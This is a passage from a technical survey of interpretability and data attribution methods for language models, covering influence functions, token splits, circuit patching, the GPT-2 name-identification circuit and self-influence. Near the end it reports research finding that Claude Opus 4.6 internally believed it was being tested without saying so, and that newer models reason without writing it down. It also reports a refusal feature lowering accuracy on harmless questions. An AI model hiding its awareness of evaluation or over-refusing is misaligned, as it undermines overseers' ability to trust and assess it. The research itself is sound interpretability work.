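Treating layers as independent ignores effects that pass between them. For example, a network might have two layers of one weight each, with both curvatures equal to 1, an entry of 0.5 linking them, and no damping. The query depends only on the first weight, so q = (1, 0), and the document directly affects only the second, so g = (0, 1). If the layers are treated as independent, the score is 0. With the link included, it is −0.67, because moving the second weight changes the predictions on the rest of the data and the first weight shifts to compensate. Both layers produce this effect together, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

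It is unclear how much ignoring the curvature between layers matters in a large language model. The discarded entries measure how similarly two layers' weights change the model's outputs (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025, *Better Hessians Matter*). Theory suggests that these entries are relatively small in networks with one hidden layer and many possible outputs, but nobody has shown this for deep networks. In experiments on small digit classifiers, Hong and colleagues traced most of the approximation error to the part of K-FAC that the eigenvalue correction is meant to fix, so the layer assumption may not be the worst part of the approximation. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) also sets the curvature between layers to zero.

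### Which layers get the influence?

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was, on average, spread nearly evenly across the layers of their 52-billion-parameter model. They divided the layers into nine blocks and compared the blocks' shares of influence for the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries. Some evenness is expected because the curvature correction and their damping both scale with the size of a layer's gradients, so a layer can't get a bigger share just by having bigger gradients throughout.

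For individual queries, the distribution of influence looked quite different from the average. Most of the influence was in the upper layers for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* and for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". Most of it was in the middle layers for the word problem about Natalia's clips, a binary-search program, and a translation into Mandarin. The 810-million-parameter model showed roughly the same pattern, but less consistently.

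Grosse and colleagues also ranked sequences using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers, and found that the middle layers generally gave the most abstract matches. In one query, the prompt was "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion was "the Consumer Price Index". The top sequence for the upper layers explained India's consumer price indices, and the top one for the lower layers reported the American index for July 2018. Both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top sequence for the middle layers discussed trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence without naming the index.

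This finding depends on people reading the top sequences and judging how abstract they are. To save computation, the researchers re-ranked only the 10,000 sequences that had scored highest across all layers, so they could have missed a sequence that was influential in only one third of the layers. A large share of influence in the middle layers suggests that the document and the query engage the same MLP weights there, but it doesn't show what those layers compute.

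Computing influence on the last layer alone, a common shortcut, probably misses a lot. To compare layers, Vitel and Chhabra (2025, *First is Not Really Better Than Last*) added noise to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned four models, and scored the training examples separately for each group of layers. They then removed the 30 per cent that ranked lowest and fine-tuned again, repeating the experiment with ten random seeds. Their estimators were simpler than EK-FAC. For Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers worked best, beating the worst choice by 10 to 15 per cent. The worst choice was usually the classification head, the final layer that outputs the label.

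The results for the other models were less consistent. Later layers worked best for RoBERTa-Large, an older and smaller model. On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of layer and estimator beat removing examples at random. The method of combining scores also mattered a great deal. When Vitel and Chhabra let each test example vote for the training examples to remove, instead of averaging the scores, one estimator applied to Mistral's classification head rose from 12th place to joint first. Averaging may therefore make an informative layer look uninformative.

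### The split by token

An MLP applies the same weights at every token position. The gradient for those weights is therefore a sum with one term for each position t, and the score splits again:

score = Σ_ℓ Σ_t q_ℓᵀ (G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ g_ℓ,t

Splitting a document's influence by layer and token gives a grid of numbers, with one row per layer and one column per token. Adding up a column gives that token's share of the document's influence. Unlike the split by layer, the split by token needs no new assumption, because the gradient is a sum over tokens.

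Reading a token's share of influence as that token's effect causes problems. Suppose a document has two tokens, the query gradient is (1, 0), and the Hessian is the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the query and document gradients. Suppose also that the tokens contribute the terms (2, 1) and (−1, 3) to the document gradient.

| | First token's term | Second token's term | First share | Second share | Total |
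|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens present | (2, 1) | (−1, 3) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| First token deleted | none | (1, 3) | none | 1 | 1 |

With both tokens present, the first seems to provide all the helpful influence, with a share of 2. But the second token's term depends on its context, and in this example deleting the first token changes that term to (1, 3). The total is still 1, so the first token's real effect is zero.

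Something like this should happen all the time in real text. If someone deletes the 7 from "7 - 4 = 3", the model has to predict the 3 from a different context, and the gradient changes at every later position. Grosse and colleagues warn of this themselves. The term at a position combines activations, which carry information from earlier tokens, with output gradients, which carry information from later ones. If attention gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop can get a large share of the influence even though deleting it might change very little.

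The highlighted token is also one place too early. If "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the split highlights "President", since the weight update happens there. The signs are also hard to interpret, and Grosse and colleagues got little insight from whether a token's share was positive or negative. In the toy case, removing the first token changes the second token's share from −1 to 1, so it would be wrong to call the second token harmful. The high scores that Kou and colleagues found for words such as "Wait" in chains of thought need similarly careful interpretation.

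The split does seem useful for finding the relevant sentence or paragraph in a long document. Grosse and colleagues also used it to screen their results, because sequences whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. For each sequence, they divided the square root of the sum of the tokens' squared shares by the sum of the shares' absolute values, and marked the sequence as spurious if the ratio exceeded two-thirds. Two tokens with equal shares and nothing elsewhere give 0.71, and three give 0.58, so the cut-off catches only extreme cases. They don't know whether the marked sequences are errors or real influence. Since they usually displayed the top sequence that passed the screen, their published examples may look somewhat more relevant than the raw rankings.

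### Erasing a token

A more direct approach is to ask what would change if a single token were missing from the training document. Grosse and colleagues separately erase each token's role as a target that the model learns to predict and its role as input for predicting later tokens.

Erasing a target means dropping its term from the loss. We can quickly calculate the effect for all tokens at once by moving the weights a small step in the curvature-corrected direction that makes the query more likely, then measuring how much each training token's log-probability rises. The tokens that rise most are the ones whose prediction would have helped the query most. But an erased target remains in the document as input. In "7 - 4 = 3, 3 * 7 = 21", the model no longer learns to write the first 3, but still receives it as input when learning to write 21.

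Grosse and colleagues found no definition of an input token's influence that satisfied them. They settled for the effect of setting the token's embedding (the list of numbers with which it enters the network) to zero, which they estimated from a slight rescaling of the embedding. This differs from removing the token, because the position still exists, other tokens can attend to it, and it holds an embedding that did not occur in training. Deleting the token would shift the position of every later token, and substituting another would make the result depend on the substitute.

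The three methods give different answers for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". The most influential sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model was a passage about hydrogen cars that contains the same statement. The simple split highlighted "of", which seems relevant only because the next word is "hydrogen". Erasing inputs picked out "water", and erasing targets picked out "hydrogen". Those two results are easier to interpret, but nobody retrained the model without these words to check them.

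Later methods mostly score tokens as targets. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores each training token by the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under two updated versions of the model, which discards the sign. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly vary the weights near their trained values and record which losses rise and fall together. This method requires no Hessian, and therefore no assumption about layers, and it scores every pair of training token and query token at once.

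On Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between "3" and "three" and between "She" and the French "elle". These links are plausible, but that doesn't show that they faithfully describe the model. In retraining tests, the method roughly matched EK-FAC on an image classifier but did worse on Pythia-14M, a tiny language model.

### Features in place of tokens

Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) object in *Correcting Influence* that the split by token implicitly assumes tokens are independent, although words in a text depend on one another. The sum holds whether or not the tokens are independent, but they are right about the interpretation, as the toy case shows. They instead divide the influence among features that are closer to independent, then map the result back onto tokens.

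The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network inserted at one layer of the model. It is trained to convert each token's internal representation into a list of features, most of which are zero, and to reconstruct the representation accurately from the few that are not. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one recognisable concept, because the autoencoder can use only a limited number at a time.

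Let P be the training document's influence on the query, up to sign, calculated from the weights above that layer, and let r_j be the activation of feature j in the document. The feature's share is then, again up to sign,

r_j × ∂P/∂r_j

This estimates how much influence would disappear if the feature were switched off. Since P depends on the whole document, the derivative includes how a feature at one token affects the gradients at other tokens, which the simple split ignores. One backward pass gives every feature's share. On Llama-3.2-1B, this cut the time per pair of training example and question from about 40 seconds to about 2 seconds.

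The shares needn't add up to the total influence. Suppose P = r₁r₂, with activations of 2 and 3. The influence is 6, and each feature gets a share of 6, because switching off either one would reduce the influence to zero. An exact formula, which averages the derivative as all the features are turned up from zero together, would give shares of 3 and 3. Yu, Ghosal and Gan start from that formula but use only the derivative at the end point, which takes less computation.

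Most pairs of autoencoder features are only weakly correlated. On Llama-3.2-1B, with 16,384 features, 98.7 per cent of pairs had a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value, compared with 64.9 per cent for text embeddings and 2.0 per cent for the model's activations just before the autoencoder. The figure was 75.4 per cent for the smaller autoencoder, with 2,048 features, that Yu, Ghosal and Gan chose for the influence experiments on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They acknowledge that uncorrelated features can still mix several concepts.

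To test the rankings, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions and inserted the autoencoder. Inserting it lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA by 2.4 percentage points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. For each test question, they averaged each feature's influence over the candidate training examples, switched off the top features, and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed for the Llama model on OpenBookQA, with the autoencoder at two layers.

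| Features switched off | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4 | 18.2 |
| 50 | 64.6 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 96.4 | 65.6 |
| 200 | 100.0 | 86.2 |

The first row is the most impressive. A model guessing among four options would change its answer about three-quarters of the time, so the bottom rows could reflect general damage. Switching off the most influential features did more harm than switching off the most active, the most frequent or random features, and keeping only the most influential features preserved more answers.

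These comparisons are weaker than they look, because none of the other rankings used the gradient of the answer. A ranking that used this gradient but ignored the training data might have done just as well. Because the test intervenes on the model while it answers a question, it shows that the features matter to the answer, but not that the model learned to use them from the training examples in question, let alone from particular words in those examples. Showing that would require editing the examples and retraining the model. Yu, Ghosal and Gan also didn't compare their method with standard attribution methods, arguing that the usual tests don't apply to features.

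*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that read both images and text, using the same kind of test. On questions about pictures, switching off the 256 most influential features changed 38.3 per cent of a Gemma model's answers, compared with 8.3 per cent for the 256 most active features. The result leaves the same question about the training examples open.

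The final step, from features back to tokens, is the least reliable. By the middle of the network, attention has mixed earlier words into each position, so a feature active at "axis" may reflect the whole phrase "Earth rotating on its axis". Yu, Ghosal and Gan describe their token maps as projections, not as the primary result. In one case, they added a short rationale to a training example about deep-sea animals and recomputed the map. Highlighting that had been spread across the answer options became concentrated on "outside of the ocean" and the names of the animals. This might mean written reasoning changes what a model learns from an example, but it is a single case, and they didn't test it by retraining.

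## How do prompt tokens contribute to an answer as they pass through the layers?

The token scores in the previous section concern what a model could learn from a document. Researchers study what the tokens of a prompt do by keeping the weights fixed and examining the model while it answers. They can attribute parts of the output to the components that produced them, or change a component's activity and see whether the answer changes.

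### The running sum

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the representation it receives, so the representation at any token position is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of this sum with a fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a score the model then converts into a probability. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the first token is e^d times as likely.

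Because the total is a sum, each logit is also a sum. Direct logit attribution credits each component with the dot product of its output and the token's direction. For example, suppose a two-layer model must choose between "Mary", with direction (1, 0), and "John", with direction (0, 1).

| Stage | Adds | Running sum | Contribution to Mary's lead | Mary's lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial numbers | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
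| Layer 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | −2 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | (3, −1) | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The last column shows the readout after each layer, computed as if the partial sum at that point were final. This model would have answered John after layer 1 and answers Mary after layer 2. Real models also rescale the total before computing the logits, so the contributions add up only if we hold the scale fixed.

Reading out early layers this way can be misleading because they may hold information in a form that only later layers convert into an answer. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating how a change at one layer affects the final layer, using a matrix of derivatives averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by computing separate averages for different clusters of activations and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readouts.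 In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably revealed intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

Direct logit attribution also ignores the effect a component has through later components. Suppose layer 2 adds (3, −1) only because layer 1 added a 2, and would otherwise add nothing. Removing layer 1 then also removes layer 2's addition, which leaves (1, 1) and reduces Mary's lead from 2 to 0. Layer 1's total effect on the lead is therefore +2, although its direct contribution is −2.

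### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

The gradient of an output with respect to a prompt token's input embedding accounts for every route through the network, but it only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 with the first unit of evidence and then stays flat. With two units of evidence, the gradient is zero, even though removing all the evidence would lower the score to 0.

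Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The score of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they depend on the baseline x′, and there is no obvious baseline for words. A list of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, and neither does a point halfway between two words.

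Relevance propagation passes the output's score back layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a share of 6 got its value of 2 from contributions of 3 and −1, those inputs get 9 and −3. The total stays at 6, but the shares become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so practical versions modify the rule. Different modifications give different scores, and the method provides no way to tell which are faithful.

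### Patching and its approximations

Patching replaces an activation to measure its effect on the answer. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and on a corrupted version with three unrelated names. They then repeat the clean run with one activation taken from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" mostly disappears, the original activation carried information that the model needed.

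Researchers can patch a component's output for all later components or for only one. Patching it for only one tests an edge, the connection between two components. Finding a circuit this way takes a separate run of the model for every edge, which is slow even in a small network.

Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. For the edge from component u to component v, its score is

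(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is a measure of performance such as Mary's lead, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. Computing these values takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested edge attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Overall, it recovered those circuits better than ACDC, an algorithm that patches edges one at a time, though ACDC did better on one task. This is surprising because its estimates of the real patching effects were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in those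 effects and tended to be about double their true size. Perhaps a crude estimate is enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones. Pruning the circuit further with ACDC worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

The method fails completely if the gradient is zero on the clean prompt. This happens when L is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is flat at the starting point. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m steps between the corrupted input z′ and the clean input z:

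(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

Suppose L = a², where a is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Patching would change L by 1, but the ordinary method predicts 0. With five steps, EAP-IG measures the slope at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and predicts 0.8. With a hundred steps it predicts 0.99.

In GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than the ordinary method at the same size, and they based their self-influence scores on such circuits. But a list of important edges doesn't explain what the components do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a different kind of language model, calls this limitation the major downside of automated methods.

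### How GPT-2 small picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to explain the components as well. It studies how GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". On 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

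(A stricter test gives a lower figure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, probably because the right name had to beat every other token and not just the other name.)

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered from 0, and each has 12 attention heads. A head is a unit that gathers information from earlier positions and writes it at the current one. It attends to a position if it gives that position a large weight. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, using patching to find the heads that affected it directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on. The main steps are:

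| Heads | Layers | Where they write | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 and 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it was |
| Previous-token heads | 2 and 4 | "went" | Record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | 5 and 6 | The second "John" | Use that record to find "went", which also marks the place of the first "John" |
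| S-inhibition heads | 7 and 8 | The final "to" | Copy the signal about the repeated name from the second "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 9 and 10 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy it into the answer |

The second "John" contributes to the answer "Mary" by making the name-mover heads attend less to the first "John". A method that only scores tokens could correctly rate "John" as important without showing how it affects the answer.

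Wang and colleagues tested whether the three name-mover heads copy names by calculating what they would output if they attended entirely to a given name. In over 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the heads promoted most, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

The test of the S-inhibition heads is more impressive. Wang and colleagues thought these heads carried two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it had first appeared. They ran the model on ordinary prompts but replaced the heads' output with what the same heads produced on prompts altered to change one or both signals. The table shows the correct name's resulting lead.

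| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. As with Texas and California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the intervention produced the specific wrong answer that the explanation predicted. The table also shows that position mattered more than the name itself. The network seems to rely mostly on a pointer to a place in the sentence, whereas a person might describe the procedure as listing the names and crossing out the one that occurs twice.

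Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with altered position signals made the lead fall at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the names had less than 8 per cent of that effect. These results support the claim that the position signal starts in those earlier heads.

The account also predicted that repeating Mary's name would cause errors, since it holds that the model uses repetition to rule out John. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. Mentioning John again instead lowered the figure to 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

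### How complete is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues tested the full circuit of 26 attention heads by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where their account gives those heads no role. The remaining circuit kept 87 per cent of the correct name's lead. They called this faithfulness, but the measure compares only outputs, so it is narrower than faithfulness in the sense of an accurate account of the process.

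A circuit can score well on this measure without including every head in the full circuit. One smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the model's original lead, while the full circuit fell short by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit and the model stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. The two stayed similar when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead. The circuit must therefore be missing something that the model can use.

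Part of the explanation is that other heads compensate for those removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads, the correct name's lead fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads in the last few layers took over, including some that had hardly contributed before, and one that had been reducing the lead began to increase it. The researchers suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but didn't test this.

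Direct logit attribution and removal can disagree because other components compensate for the removed one. In an ordinary run, the name-mover heads supply much of the lead, yet removing them barely changes it. Both results can be right, since attribution measures what a component contributes and removal measures how much the output changes without it. Attribution seems more relevant for explaining a particular answer, because removal alone would wrongly suggest that the name-mover heads had little to do with it.

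The account is also mostly about attention. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs for later work and couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

The 87 per cent figure depends on how one removes the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same procedure, and then retested the circuit for names with several variations.

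Removing edges instead of whole components gave much higher scores. When the removal also followed the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This is worrying because this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed. Removing components at every token position lowered the scores, and so did using activations from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average over many.

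How closely a circuit appears to match the full model also depends on how the results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit alone. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 98 per cent, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75 and 1,000, gives 538. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, which hides large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent on some prompts. The circuit matches the model on average but often doesn't match it on an individual sentence, which matters to anyone trying to explain a particular answer.

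Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything the head contributes, including anything that helps the model predict that a name should come next. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes one name from another. Miller and colleagues argue that neither method is correct in general, because the choice between them partly defines the task.

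Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct algorithm was known. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens, which were the same for every input. Setting it to zero broke the program, but replacing it with its value on another input changed nothing. An earlier study had counted such edges as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three search algorithms had failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement as the algorithms, and had all three work on edges, the algorithms recovered it perfectly.

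This also weakens the evidence for edge attribution patching. Syed and colleagues judged it by its overlap with circuits that people had found, and those people might have found different circuits if they had removed components in another way.

### Larger models

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace the influence of each prompt token in Claude 3.5 Haiku through features instead of whole heads and MLPs. They replaced the MLPs with a network of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. The graph for a prompt shows how much each active feature directly contributes to later features and to the answer. They used these graphs to find the intermediate steps for Texas and for 4 + 5.

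The substitute doesn't reproduce the original MLP output exactly, so the graph includes an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the part of that output the features miss. Adding these terms recovers the original output, but they have no interpretation, and any path that reaches one stops there. The losses compound over several steps. In a hypothetical case where a quarter of the influence at each step comes from error terms, only 56 per cent remains traceable after two steps and 32 per cent after four.

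Sparse features can miss a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Attribution graphs avoid this loss of performance by including error terms, but those terms don't explain what the features miss.

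Attribution graphs of this kind also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can show that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why it attended there. For the names task, they would leave out how the S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads' attention away from "John".

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where this kind of step was crucial. The model answered all of 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1 per cent of them after the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. They traced the errors to an interaction between features that detect harm and a feature associated with refusal, which made certain attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent. This is good evidence that the feature was a cause of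 the errors, but it doesn't show how the model came to activate it.

Some researchers now think that substitute features are unnecessary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the individual neurons in the MLPs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Short written descriptions of the neurons were enough to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire, and simulations based on them repaired 73 per cent of the damage from removing a neuron.

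These results are encouraging but limited. The 95 per cent comes from a fairly easy test, telling relevant passages apart from random text, and the simulations covered only strong activations. Bushnaq also warned that a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability. Cammarata, who also worked on the neuron study, claims more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a particular answer.

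Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems whose solutions it could test directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved from aiming mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

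Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also developed a way to translate a model's activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The descriptions cover what an activation represents, not which prompt tokens produced it or whether the model used it. Training also rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful wording, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

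## Can the self-influence of tokens reveal the steps of a model's reasoning?

Self-influence is the influence score of an example on itself. Researchers normally use it to study training data, but Zhang and colleagues computed it for every token of a prompt at every layer of GPT-2 and interpreted the changes between layers as a trace of the model's reasoning. Whether this could work depends on what self-influence measures, which is fairly clear from its earlier uses.

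### What self-influence measures

To get self-influence from the influence formula, take the log-probability of the training example itself as the query. The query gradient is then −∇L(z), and the score becomes

∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The self-influence of a training example z estimates how quickly the model's fit to z would improve if z had more weight in training. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, this score can't be negative, because giving an example more weight can't make the model fit it worse.

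In the one-weight model trained on 2, 4 and 9, the gradients at θ = 5 are 3, 1 and −4. Because the curvature is 1, the self-influence scores are the squared gradients: 9, 1 and 16. The training value 9 has the highest score because it is furthest from the model's prediction.

Self-influence is closely related to leverage, which statisticians use to find data points with an unusually strong effect on a regression. A point's leverage is how far its fitted value moves when its measured value rises by 1. If a line through the origin is fitted to four points, three at x = 1 and one at x = 3, each point's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of all the x² values, which is 12. The far point has a leverage of 0.75, and the others have 0.08 each. With squared-error loss (halved, as before), self-influence is the number of points times the leverage times the squared error. If every point misses the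 line by 1, the far point has a self-influence of 3, and the others have 0.33 each. An example can therefore have high self-influence because the model fits it badly, because few other examples resemble it, or both.

Mislabelled examples tend to meet both conditions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that clean examples usually score low because the rest of the data supports them, while a model has to adjust to fit a wrong label. Garima, Liu and colleagues used this to test TracIn in the paper that introduced it, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). They changed 10 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to the wrong label that a trained model rated most likely. Then they retrained and ranked the examples by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of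 the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer in this test, but TracIn also did better on handwritten digits, where both used all the weights. In a similar test on digits, *f-INE* (2025) found a smaller gap between the two.

The other established use is measuring memorisation. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define a model's memorisation of a training example as the probability that it predicts the example's label when trained on the full dataset, minus that probability when the example is left out. They also call this self-influence. Measuring it directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 models on random 70 per cent subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the models trained on each image with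 those that weren't. About 32 per cent of the images scored at least 0.3, and these were a mixture of unusual images, outliers and labelling mistakes. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) explains that the influence formula approximates the effect of removing an example by changing its weight slightly.

A high self-influence score doesn't show how important an example is to the model in general. Feldman and Zhang found that removing the memorised images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images, which means that many of the memorised images were useful. But in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), removing the images with the lowest self-influence did more damage than removing those with the highest. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) also points out that when a memorised text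 has near-duplicates, each copy can have low self-influence, because the model would have learned the same thing from the others.

To save computation, Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of the network, but the resulting estimates failed completely to detect memorised examples. Self-influence in one layer may therefore be very different from self-influence in the whole network.

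Self-influence concerns what a model learns from a training example. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) contrasts it with cross-influence, the effect of one training example on the predictions for another. Both compare models trained on different data, so neither directly shows how a single trained model processes its input.

### Self-influence and contribution

A small linear model shows how much self-influence can differ from a feature's contribution to an output. With weights (2, 0) and input (3, 1), the model predicts 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. The first feature contributes all of this, since the second has a weight of zero.

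Computing self-influence also requires a label. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, self-influence is the sum of the gradient's squared entries, and each feature contributes the square of its entry.

| Label | Error | Gradient | First feature's share | Second feature's share | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
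| 6 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | (−3, −1) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | −2 | (−6, −2) | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The model does the same calculation in every row, because only the label changes and the model doesn't use the label to make its prediction. When the prediction is right, the first feature gets no credit, although it alone produced the answer. When the prediction is wrong, the second feature gets a share although it contributed nothing, because training on this example would change its weight too.

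Curvature can make the mismatch worse. If the second feature is rare in the training data, the loss might have a curvature of only 0.1 in that direction. With a label of 7, the second feature's share is then 1/0.1 = 10, which is more than the 9 for the first feature, even though the first feature alone produced the prediction.

Something similar should happen in a language model, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct token approaches 1. If a model works out the correct answer and is nearly certain of it, the answer's tokens may therefore have almost no self-influence.

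Self-influence should still carry some information about the computation, because a token's gradient in a layer would be zero if the loss didn't depend on what the layer did at that token. A high score therefore suggests that the layer's output there matters to the loss. But the score also depends on the size of the activations and on the curvature. It also multiplies the gradient by itself, which removes the sign, so a token that pushes the model towards the wrong name can score as high as one that pushes it towards the right name.

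### The SICAF study

Zhang and colleagues call their method the Self-Influence Circuit Analysis Framework (SICAF). They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 generated sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the model must name the person who receives something. They chose this model and task because other researchers had already studied the circuit in detail.

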